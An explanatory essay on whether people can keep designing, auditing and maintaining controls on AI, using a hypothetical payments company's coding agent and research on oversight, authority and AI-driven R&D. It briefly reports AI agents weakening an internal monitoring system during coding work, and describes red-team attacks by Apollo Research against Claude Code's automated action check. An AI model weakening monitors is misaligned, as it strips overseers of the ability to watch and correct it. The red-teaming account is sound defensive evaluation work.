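# Can people keep the work of designing and auditing controls on AI?

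## What work do people do on AI controls, and what would it mean for it to last?

AI controls are the rules, limits, tests, monitors, audits and stop mechanisms that constrain what an AI system does. For example, a bank that lets an AI system answer its customers limits what the system may promise them, and a hospital tests a diagnostic model before its doctors rely on it. Until recently, people did nearly all the work behind such controls. They decided what the system must not do, checked whether the limits held, and repaired them when they did not. AI systems now do some of this work too, and as they improve they may become able to do all of it. It is unclear which parts of the work people can keep, and what keeping it would mean.

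### A company and its coding agent

A payments company might use an AI agent to write and deploy its software. An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task through many steps and acts on other software without a person directing each step. Nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions such a system might take, or every way it might fail, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

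So the company puts controls on its agent. Permission rules determine which commands it may run. It may change code in the company's private repository, but it may not open the table of card numbers, and it must wait for approval before it deletes anything. Every new version of the software must pass tests before it goes live. A monitor is a program, often a second AI model, that watches the agent's actions as they happen. It blocks those it rates as dangerous and alerts an engineer on duty, who can halt the agent. An outside firm audits all of these controls once a year.

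The head of security writes the permission rules. Engineers write the tests, and a small platform team repairs the tests and the monitor when they break. The outside auditors check everybody's work, including the head of security's. Fewer people can change the controls than work under them. The head of security and one deputy can alter the permission rules, but the engineers who use the agent cannot. Real products have the same structure. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an organisation can put its rules into managed settings that individual users cannot override, and Anthropic tells anyone without access to those settings to contact one of the account's owners. The agent should not be able to change the controls either. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system during routine coding work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says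 its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

The example involves three kinds of work. Specifying means deciding and writing down what an AI system should and must not do. It takes more thought than listing forbidden commands. A rule like "The agent may upload code" is incomplete, because an upload to the team's private repository is routine and the same upload to a public one is a leak. Anthropic ran into this problem, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company's automated check on agent actions came to look at an upload's destination before allowing it. Somebody had to decide that the destination mattered, and somebody at the payments company also has to decide whether a contractor's repository counts as private.

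Auditing means checking, before release or at intervals, whether a system and its controls do what people intend. Auditors also examine the routine tests, because a system can pass its tests and still fail at its job. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in use it missed two thirds of cases, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A company may also write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The auditor then looks for flaws in that argument.

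Maintaining controls means repairing and updating them as systems and circumstances change. If the payments company moves its agent to a newer model, a monitor that suited the old model may miss the new one's mistakes. A change in a system's logic can also make its human supervisors' earlier training obsolete, so a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, asks institutions to re-evaluate their human oversight procedures whenever they update an automated decision system (EDPS 2026).

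Fixes to AI controls also need auditing. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the automated check in Claude Code and passed its successful attacks to Anthropic, which strengthened the check. Apollo then tested the new version with attacks Anthropic had never seen. By Anthropic's account, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the old version had caught, a problem that only retesting could reveal. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary use because the attacks were synthetic and designed to find weak points.

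### Human in the loop and human oversight

Most of what people do while an AI system runs falls under human oversight, which is any arrangement by which people watch, correct or stop the system. One form is a human in the loop, a person who must approve each of the system's actions or decisions.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a human in the loop to a gate, because the process produces nothing without that person's contribution. Other overseers hold a switch, meaning that the process runs by default and they can step in to change or stop it. Suppose the payments company replaces "the agent waits until an engineer approves" with "the agent goes ahead unless an engineer objects within ten minutes". The engineer sees the same screen and may press the same button, but if the engineer does nothing, the agent now goes ahead instead of waiting.

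People can control an AI agent without watching it in real time. An engineer on duty can stop an action under way, while auditors who arrive months later can only change what the agent does next. A head of security acts beforehand by limiting what the agent may do. Baum and Laux count all three as corrective roles, provided that people can revisit the head of security's limits based on how the system behaves. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish, in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, between people who correct single outputs, people who redesign or retrain the system when they see a pattern, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties.

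Narayanan and Kapoor call human in the loop an extreme form of oversight because a person second-guesses every decision. If an agent issues 400 commands in a working day and an engineer takes a minute to review each one, she spends six hours and forty minutes on approvals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that in most settings either the person will become a rubber stamp or the firm will lose out to a less careful one. They describe reliance on alignment as the opposite extreme. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system's own aims and behaviour match what people want, and a company that trusted it completely would leave every safety decision during operation to the system. They see more promise in controls between these extremes, such as audits, monitors that call a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, circuit breakers that halt operations past a set threshold, access limited to the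 minimum resources, and actions that people can undo.

Their objection is strong against requiring approval for everything, but weaker if only a few actions need it. Baum and Laux point out that a person's role depends on the process. A car may need its driver's confirmation to change lanes, choose its route unless the driver overrides it, and brake in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The payments company can likewise require approval for the agent's actions on the live payment servers and let it work freely everywhere else.

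Baum and Laux go further than Narayanan and Kapoor and deny that being in the loop makes someone an overseer. They define an overseer as someone outside the process who is prepared and able to intervene, whereas a person whose click the process needs is part of it. The same person can fill both roles, but loses some critical distance by doing so. The wider usage, which counts a human in the loop as an overseer, is simpler, and the choice matters little as long as nobody treats a mandatory click as proof of oversight.

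### Presence, influence and authority

A person who works on a control can have presence, influence and authority, and can lose any one of them while keeping the others. Presence means holding the post, influence means that the person's judgement changes the result, and authority means that the person's decision is final.

Suppose the payments company makes an engineer approve every command, and she approves them all. She has authority on paper, since the agent cannot act without her, but the company could replace her with a script that always answers yes and get the same software. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this kind of arrangement "fictional human oversight". It uses the term wherever a reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence or power to judge independently.

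A reviewer who approves nearly everything may still have influence, because a well-behaved agent deserves approval. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, most of which probably concern harmless commands. Measuring influence requires planting a command that deserves refusal. In a test for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The testers were not protecting their own projects, and Anthropic was making a case for replacing such prompts with its automated check, so engineers guarding their own systems may well do better. The method is still sound, because it compares what happens with the person's judgement to what would have happened without it. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people with little influence over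 single commands can have considerable influence over the direction of the work.

A person's influence over decisions can vary within a single job. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, describes a recruiter whose software sorts applicants into green, amber and red. She was trained to review all of them, but she studies the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though she clicked on each one.

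The ICO also does not count the people who configured the scoring, because they did their work before anyone applied and could not alter a particular outcome. This is in tension with Baum and Laux's view that limits set in advance can be a form of correction, but the two have different people in mind. A rejected applicant wants someone to have looked at her application, while the payments company wants to know whether its head of security still shapes what the agent does in a thousand deployments she never sees. The company's concern matters more for work on controls, because people nearly always specify controls in advance, and a person can have great influence through a rule without taking part in any decision made under it.

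Authority can come with very little technical knowledge. A health minister who approves a vaccination schedule may be unable to read the trial data behind it, yet her signature settles the matter. Economists have a model of her position. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model a superior becomes well enough informed to judge for herself with probability *E*, and then picks the option she likes best, worth *B* to her. Otherwise she accepts what her subordinate proposes. The subordinate is informed with probability *e*, and his favourite option is worth, on average, a fraction *α* of *B* to her. Her expected gain is

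*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of informing herself. Say the minister can judge for herself one time in ten and her advisers know the options nine times in ten. If the advisers largely share her aims, with *α* at 0.9, she gets about 83% of the best possible outcome before costs. If *α* is 0.2 she gets about 26%. Her formal authority and her ignorance are the same in both cases.

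Rubber-stamping can therefore be the best use of a minister's time if her advisers are good, but she cannot tell from her signature alone whether they are. The model takes *α* as given. With human advisers, a minister can use their careers, their reputations and rival experts to help her estimate it. With an AI adviser, *α* is close to what researchers mean by alignment, and an audit would be trying to find out much the same thing. Even without expertise, the minister keeps some influence over what the schedule is for and whom to protect first. Overload and urgency reduce the rest of her influence. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with too many decisions or too little time ends up endorsing proposals she would have rejected had she looked at them.

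People can also have knowledge without authority. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recounts that Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Advisers without authority can still have influence if somebody listens. The payments company's auditors cannot switch off the agent, but the board will probably do so if they report serious enough problems.

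### What lasting would mean

Work on AI controls will last only if people keep doing it once AI systems can do it just as well. Work that people keep only because AI systems do it badly will disappear when the systems improve. How much time people have to prepare for this depends partly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human work. The faster one system replaces another, the less time people have to rewrite the rules and repeat the audits.

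Whether the work lasts is a separate question for specifying, auditing and maintaining controls. Once AI systems can do the task, does a person still hold the post? Does that person's judgement still change the result? Is their decision still final? What has to be true for each of these to hold? The answers can differ. The payments company might let an AI system repair its tests every night, with nobody in the post, while the head of security still writes the rules and the board still decides whether the agent runs at all. Or it might keep all its auditors but give them reports they have no means of checking. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI. Taken by itself, that prediction is about whether people hold the posts, and it could come true in either case.

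Some of the conditions concern the individual overseer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) starts from the premise that an effective overseer needs causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. An engineer on duty therefore needs a working halt button, a view of what the agent is doing, the steadiness to act on what she sees, and a stronger wish to catch faults than to ship on time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI models that build and test software, turns similar conditions into measures a company can track, such as how many planted faults a reviewer catches unaided and how long a halt takes in a drill.

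Other conditions concern the organisation. Even if the payments company gives its engineer everything on these lists, she won't be allowed to shut the agent off if the company's own staff can no longer deploy software by hand, or if a day without the agent would cost more than the board will accept.

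## Why might specifying and auditing remain human work?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep specifying and auditing AI. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes AI as a "normal" technology, meaning that it may change the economy as deeply as electricity did, but over decades, and that people can control it as they do other tools. They argue that people who use AI stay ahead of AI systems working alone, that specifying takes up a large part of any project, that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using, and that factory workers have already moved from making things to supervising machines that make them.

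### People with AI against AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can rank people and machines on one scale of intelligence. They prefer to compare power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and they trace human power mostly to knowledge and tools. People today can do far more than their distant ancestors with nearly the same bodies and brains. AI is one of their tools, so improving it makes people more capable. To threaten human control, an AI system would have to outdo people who have AI systems of their own, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this could happen in relatively few kinds of work.

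A chess player who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the slowness of human thought, which they think doesn't matter in most work. Where a job needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate only the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole. In many other fields, they think, chance limits how well people or AI can do, and people already perform close to that limit. They predict, for example, that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections.

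AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by forecasters who expect recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years, replies that chance may well limit how accurate forecasts can be, but that nothing fixes this limit at the human level. Forecasting has kept improving. In the 1980s Philip Tetlock began to test forecasters statistically and found a few who beat the previous best. Around 2015 the website Metaculus found ways of weighting and combining forecasts that beat single forecasters. Anyone who had looked for the limit in 1980 would have settled on professional pundits. The paper also argues that a large difference in intelligence can matter without a tidy scale to measure it on, since size is hard to define too and a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The reply about the limit is convincing, because the history of forecasting, the field Narayanan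 and Kapoor chose, gives little support for their prediction of where the limit lies.

The comparison also hides a difficulty for auditing. A person can always match an AI system by accepting whatever it proposes, but she improves on it only if her corrections are right more often than wrong. Suppose the payments company's AI auditor reaches the wrong verdict on five releases out of 100, and a human auditor overturns ten of its verdicts. If three of those ten verdicts were wrong and seven were right, the company ends up with nine wrong verdicts, two that she missed and seven that she introduced. The same difficulty arose in chess. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted games between teams of people and programs because he believed a team would beat a program alone. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner may add nothing.

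### Specifying as a share of the work

Narayanan and Kapoor observe that anyone who has hired outside programmers knows how much effort it takes to say exactly what one wants, and they expect people to keep doing this at the boundaries between AI systems that handle different tasks. Narayanan's (2026) keynote to the machine learning conference ICML, *What will be left for us to work on?*, divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to answer for it. Coding was perhaps a third of the job to begin with. If so, an AI system that coded instantly would make a project at most one and a half times as fast, and people would spend all their time on the other two thirds.

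In mathematics, much can go wrong when people state a task badly, even if a computer checks the result perfectly. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks a proof step by step. Left to Solve, a website where anyone can set an AI agent to work on open problems, lists 57,410 of them, of which 1,939 already have a statement in Lean. A proof checker accepts or rejects each solution with no person involved, but it can only establish that a proof fits the statement written in Lean. If someone translated the problem wrongly, the agent may prove something nobody asked about. This has happened on the site, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. Some problems need work even before translation. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, some of them ambiguous, and Thomas Bloom, who collects them on a website, had to work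 out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

These cases show that specifying is separate work, and that an automatic check on the answer does not replace it. They do not show who will do it best. Part of specifying is a skill, such as foreseeing that the destination of an upload matters. AI systems can acquire that skill, and may come to think of cases that no head of security would. The rest of specifying is deciding what is wanted. Whether the payments company wants its contractors to see its code depends on its owners and managers, and an AI system's guess about this is correct only if it matches what they want. This gives people a reason to keep the final say on what an AI system is for, but it does not mean that many people will have specifying jobs or write the rules themselves. Specifying could also become a larger share of human work without people doing more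 of it, if AI takes over the rest of their work.

### Markets and factories

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to play the main role in keeping AI under control, with regulation in support. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety caused part of the difference. They also concede that races to cut corners on safety have been very common, in industries such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking, because companies could leave other people to bear the consequences until regulators stepped in.

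The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most careful users, such as hospitals that buy a prediction tool after long meetings, when the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cites a survey which found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals deciding to adopt it. The group also points to the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025. Its owner briefly withdrew it, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to look over a treatment plan has not removed any of the hospital's controls. But it does show that a tool can spread through a careful profession before the people responsible for controls have any say.

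Even if bad control always cost companies money, they would pay for good control whether people or AI provided it. A company that loses money whenever its agent deletes customer records will buy the cheapest way to prevent this. Once an AI monitor costs less than an engineer and misses no more errors, the company has a financial reason to choose the monitor.

The factory analogy has a similar weakness. Before the Industrial Revolution most people did manual work. As machines took over manual tasks, factory jobs became partly control, such as monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and responding to breakdowns, and partly tasks that machines could not yet do. Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who stays in charge while the machine does the lifting. By his estimate, each wave of new programming tools made programmers nearly ten times as productive,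 yet employment in software grew by a factor of something like 10,000 because people wanted so much more software.

Unlike a crane, though, an AI system can supervise another of its kind. Auditing is cognitive work, like coding. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, has yet to hear why AI could not do any particular thing a person does, "including manage other AIs", and suggests how developers might achieve this: pay enough people to record themselves doing the task, then train the next model on the recordings. That may not work for every task, but the burden of proof should be on those who claim AI cannot do one. People supervised the machines of the Industrial Revolution because the machines could not supervise themselves, and the analogy holds only for as long as AI cannot do it either. Narayanan and Kapoor also quote Karen Levy, who studies truck drivers, on the inspections,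 repairs and paperwork that drivers do besides driving. Levy expects machines to take on these tasks much later than highway driving, which is a reason to expect delay.

### What AI systems learn last

In the keynote, Narayanan gives a better reason to think that auditing in particular will be slow to automate. He argues that AI is much better at tasks whose results somebody can verify than at tasks whose results nobody can. If a computer can score the answer, as when code has to pass a set of tests, developers can have a model try many times and train it on the scores. Fuzzy tasks offer no such score, because they lack clear criteria of success and competent judges may disagree on them. Narayanan expects AI to do more and more of the building, because building is mostly verifiable, and people to spend more of their effort on deciding what makes a system good and finding out whether a given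 system is. He adds that each time AI becomes more capable, somebody needs to evaluate it again for lawyers, journalists and every other group that wants to use it.

His second piece of evidence is about reliability. Narayanan's team measured agents on ten to twelve metrics in four groups: whether an agent gets the same result every time, whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether it can tell if it has succeeded, and whether people can recover from its failures. The team used two benchmarks to test models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically over that period, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

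The difference affects how much people have to check. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks might succeed every time at 70 tasks out of 100 and fail every time at the other 30. The payments company could then give it those 70 and not check its work. Or the agent might fail at each of the 100 tasks three times in ten, without warning, and then somebody has to check all of them. According to Narayanan, none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguishes these two cases. He concludes that for now a company can have at most two of three things in one agent: general ability, high-stakes work, and no human involvement.

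This explains well why people still check agents in 2026. It is weak evidence about a more distant future, because reliability did rise, and the remaining gap gives people work only while AI does that work badly. Verifiability is a more durable obstacle, but people can reduce it by turning fuzzy questions into checkable ones. Some auditing already works like this. Formal verification, which Narayanan and Kapoor count among the methods of control, uses mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification, and engineers now apply it to AI-written code. Once somebody has a precise specification, a machine can do that part of the audit.

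Narayanan also calls automated peer review of research papers a trap, because researchers would be giving AI systems control over the direction of their field. Peer review is among the fuzziest kinds of work, and automating it is a trap only because AI can do it at least passably. His concern about control is a reason why people ought to keep judging papers, and unlike the argument from verifiability, it would still apply if AI judged well.

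### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In the keynote, Narayanan called creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task". He said there might be a few counterexamples in narrow domains, but thought language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections between distant fields that people associate with great discoveries. Many people agreed, and in August, after an OpenAI model had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* still reported the view that AI combines existing insights and does not make leaps of its own.

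On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results from an internal model that it had set to work on about 4,000 open problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt, and that each took about three hours of computing on average. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 counterexamples among them, and most of the rest were general proofs.

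One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. If P does not equal NP, as nearly everyone believes, no efficient algorithm can do it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) published what his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, texted him that night. She is a complexity theorist who has worked towards a proof for as long as he has known her. She wrote that the proof depends on a "completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes that specialists had been using, and on a crazy recursive construction.

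Other proofs connected distant fields. Roman Sauer, a mathematician who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how systems behave in the long run. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in his view, could not be farther apart. Sauer also observes that human mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again, so reusing a known trick does not by itself distinguish the model from them.

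So Narayanan's claim about creativity failed within three months, at least for mathematics. The results also count against his and Kapoor's explanation of why AI overtook people at chess, since Moshkovitz had no time limit. One could still say that the model won through speed, because it did decades' worth of thinking in hours, but then speed matters in far more kinds of work than they allow. The pace has not slowed since. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP≠VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, now calls AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems.

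People still contributed to this work, mostly near the beginning. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November. By his own account, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. Near the finish, he wrote, Claude far outpaced him. Someone also had to think the hypothesis worth proving. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes the remaining human contribution as "taste", an intuition for which techniques are promising and which conjectures to make next. Mathematicians acquired that taste by struggling with open problems, so it is unclear where the next generation will get it.

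Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as a Lean library of 17 million lines, far more than any person could read. Singal (2026) recounts in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that a day later the two organisations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics announced "full confidence" that the proof was correct. With a proof like this, people can leave checking the steps to Lean, but they have to make sure that the final statement really is the Riemann hypothesis and that Lean's checker is sound.

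Checking the statement takes time and expertise. Four days after the October release, 42% of the results had complete Lean certificates, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, according to Leech and colleagues. When OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a theory of the forces inside the atomic nucleus, the physics blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) complained that the press release did not make clear what "existence" meant. OpenAI gave experts led by the physicist David Gross access to the unpublished work, and the mathematicians who advise the company on such releases urged it to publish the details at once. AI also helped with some of the reading. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to follow without it, and asked another OpenAI model to assemble the proof's main claims from statements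 scattered through the text.

Controls on AI are harder to audit than theorems. The payments company has no Lean statement of "this agent will never leak a customer's card number" that a checker could verify. The mathematics therefore supports Narayanan's broader point that AI masters verifiable tasks first. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *The newsletter at a glance*, also list an essay from August 2026 that finds AI agents not yet able to do open-ended AI research. That essay is modest support, since it draws on two case studies and predates the October results. But nobody can now count on creativity to keep auditors in work, because if finding a flaw in a safety case takes an original idea, AI systems may well have the idea first.

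### How long the argument could hold

Narayanan and Kapoor claim less than their critics sometimes suggest. They describe what they consider the median outcome, leave out military AI, and decline to predict what comes after the world they describe. In the keynote, Narayanan presents his framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes the future unlike the past. He says his ideas about creativity are hypotheses that need testing. He also says that the future he hopes for is not guaranteed, and that in some distant future it may become impossible for people to stay ahead.

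Narayanan does not think recursive self-improvement would bring this about quickly. He argues that it could make models faster and more efficient, since speed and efficiency are easy to measure, but that putting AI to use would still take decades, because organisations change slowly, regulations have to change, and much professional knowledge exists only in people's heads. He makes the same case about bottlenecks to Yascha Mounk in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. This argument is strongest for hospitals and law firms and much weaker for AI developers, which face little regulation and, as the AI Futures Project points out, start using their newest models at once. Much of the most important work on controls takes place inside those companies.

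The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. The AI Futures Project considers control an important part of any safety plan while AI is near human level, because it gives people time to find something better. It also grants that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. It compares ordinary controls past that stage to a good password, which protects against common criminals but not against a determined intelligence agency. The two sides disagree about how long the early stage will last, and neither can show that from the way people audit AI today.

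### If AI did everything better

Even if AI systems come to specify and audit better than any person, people might still have this work to do, for three reasons unrelated to skill.

Economists call the first reason comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, its time is limited, so using it for one task means not using it for another. For example, the payments company might need drafts of new permission rules and audits of those drafts, and it could hire a person or rent an AI system by the hour.

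| | Drafts per hour | Audits per hour | Drafts given up for one audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The person is 100 times slower than the AI at drafting and 20 times slower at auditing. She should still audit, because an audit takes the AI as long as ten drafts but takes her only as long as two. If every draft needs one audit, an hour of AI time alone yields about 9.1 audited drafts. Adding an hour of her time raises the total to about 9.5 if she audits, but only to about 9.2 if she drafts.

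The result depends on the AI's advantage over the person being larger in drafting than in auditing. Narayanan predicts this because drafts are easier to verify than audits. But if a later model could do 100 audits an hour, an audit would take it only as long as a draft, and the company would do better to have the person write drafts and the AI audit them.

The argument that people will keep this work is even weaker if AI time is cheap. If an hour of a person's auditing saves a company three minutes of AI time, and AI time costs $2 an hour, her work is worth ten cents an hour to the company, which won't hire her at any wage she could live on. Paying her $40 an hour would make sense only if AI time cost at least $800 an hour. That could happen if chips were very scarce, but the price of AI for a given level of performance has been falling fast.

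The calculation also treats all audits as equally good, but auditors differ in what they miss. Suppose the AI system finds 99 out of 100 serious flaws and the person finds 60. Giving her the audit would then let through 40 times as many serious flaws, and in software that moves customers' money, the AI time saved would not make up for that. She also takes two hours over an audit that the AI system finishes in six minutes, which matters if a security fix is waiting.

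Even when the cost comparison favours employing her, it gives her a place in the work and perhaps some influence, but no authority. The company employs her because her time costs less than the AI system's, a reason that doesn't require her verdict to be final. It can still have the AI system choose which drafts she sees, recheck her findings, and overrule them.

The second reason is preference, since people sometimes care how something was done as well as the result. Chess is more popular than it was before computers beat the world champion, because spectators want to watch people play, and some customers pay extra for a hand-sewn suit. Few people value audits in this way. Bank customers may feel safer knowing that a person has approved the bank's AI system, but they want safety, and that feeling would probably fade if audits by AI proved safer. Preferences could change in other areas too,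 and hardly anyone would insist on a human doctor if machines became much better.

The third reason is moral. Many people believe that a person ought to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a defendant or firing a weapon, even if a machine would decide just as well. Some hold that only a person can answer for such a decision. Others think that a defendant is owed judgement by a fellow human. Narayanan also objects on moral grounds to companies that AI systems own and run, and would oppose them even if the systems were aligned. The moral argument applies more to specifying controls on AI than to auditing them, because a rule about what an AI system may do to people determines how those people will be treated, while much of auditing is fact-finding.

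This is the only one of the three reasons that supports human authority directly. How long it holds depends on its justification. Suppose two hospitals require a doctor to approve an AI system's decisions to withdraw treatment, one because doctors catch the system's mistakes and the other because families are entitled to an answer from someone who can be held responsible. Once the system makes fewer mistakes than the doctors do, the first hospital has to reconsider its rule, while the second can keep its rule but may have to accept some worse decisions.

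## How much of this work do AI systems already do?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems now use those systems to build, test and monitor the next ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published figures on how much of the work AI does, but most of the figures cover AI research and development as a whole, and controls are a small part of that. In one week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic spent on AI research and development, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Safety work's share of the computing power used for AI-driven research was about 12%. If the AI-driven research is part of the total, AI drove about twice as large a share of Anthropic's safety computing that week as of its research computing overall. This is a crude measure, but it gives no reason to think that people have reserved safety work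 for themselves.

### What the companies count

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. The company counts lines that go into production and that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have also cited 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

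Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This figure and Anthropic's come from different companies, but both could be true of the same one. Suppose an engineer at the payments company asks for a new spending limit in two sentences, and the agent writes 500 lines. That would count as 500 lines of AI work under Anthropic's method and as one change that a person steered under DeepMind's.

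Anthropic has since tried to measure how much of its research AI leads, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no person in the loop). Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means working at AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL4 or AL3, where AI does large portions under close human direction. Anthropic found no area of the work at AL5. It based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, so they depend on what staff wrote down.

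OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Very little of what they wrote was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

None of these figures measures influence. A person can steer a code change by typing "yes, continue", and another can settle the design of a whole system in a morning and leave every line to agents. *Atria Dawn* (Guo, Gui and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from records that a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai kept while building an AI model. The team collected 769 task records from 56 people and asked who proposed each option and who chose it. In 55.4% of decisions about methods, AI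 proposed the option and a person chose it. AI proposed far fewer goals (16.9%). People made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods and 93.4% of those about goals.

The team's revision records are better evidence of people's influence on the work than their authority to make the final choice. Of 627 AI outputs, 354 were substantially revised, and in about 95% of those cases a person either edited the output or told the AI what to change. Human judgement therefore substantially changed about 53% of the outputs. These figures rely on the participants' own accounts, and people may overrate their part in shared work. Each intervention also covers more work than it used to. Among 22 of the participants, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 between 7 August and 4 September.

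### Writing the rules

Anthropic has written a constitution for Claude, a document on how the model should behave, and OpenAI has a counterpart called the Model Spec. The people who shape the constitution include Joe Carlsmith, who spent years on AI safety at the funder Coefficient Giving before he joined Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*

Most specifying happens on a smaller scale, whenever somebody tells an agent what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

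People also need to specify less than before. On Anthropic's most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged success, so the 76% figure is less reliable than the trend. The trend weakens Narayanan's argument that specifying tasks will fill the time that AI saves on coding. If an agent can work out the method from a vague request, people only have to settle the goal and the limits, which may take much less time.

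Sometimes people stop setting limits on AI agents without handing that job to AI. Many of the researchers who built Atria Dawn ran their coding agents in modes that skip permission requests, so that long runs would not stall. Guo and colleagues concede that the limits were a matter of convenience, and that nobody had deliberately decided how much authority the agents should have.

### Tests and audits

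In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of a safety research project run from start to finish by agents built on Claude. The agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000.

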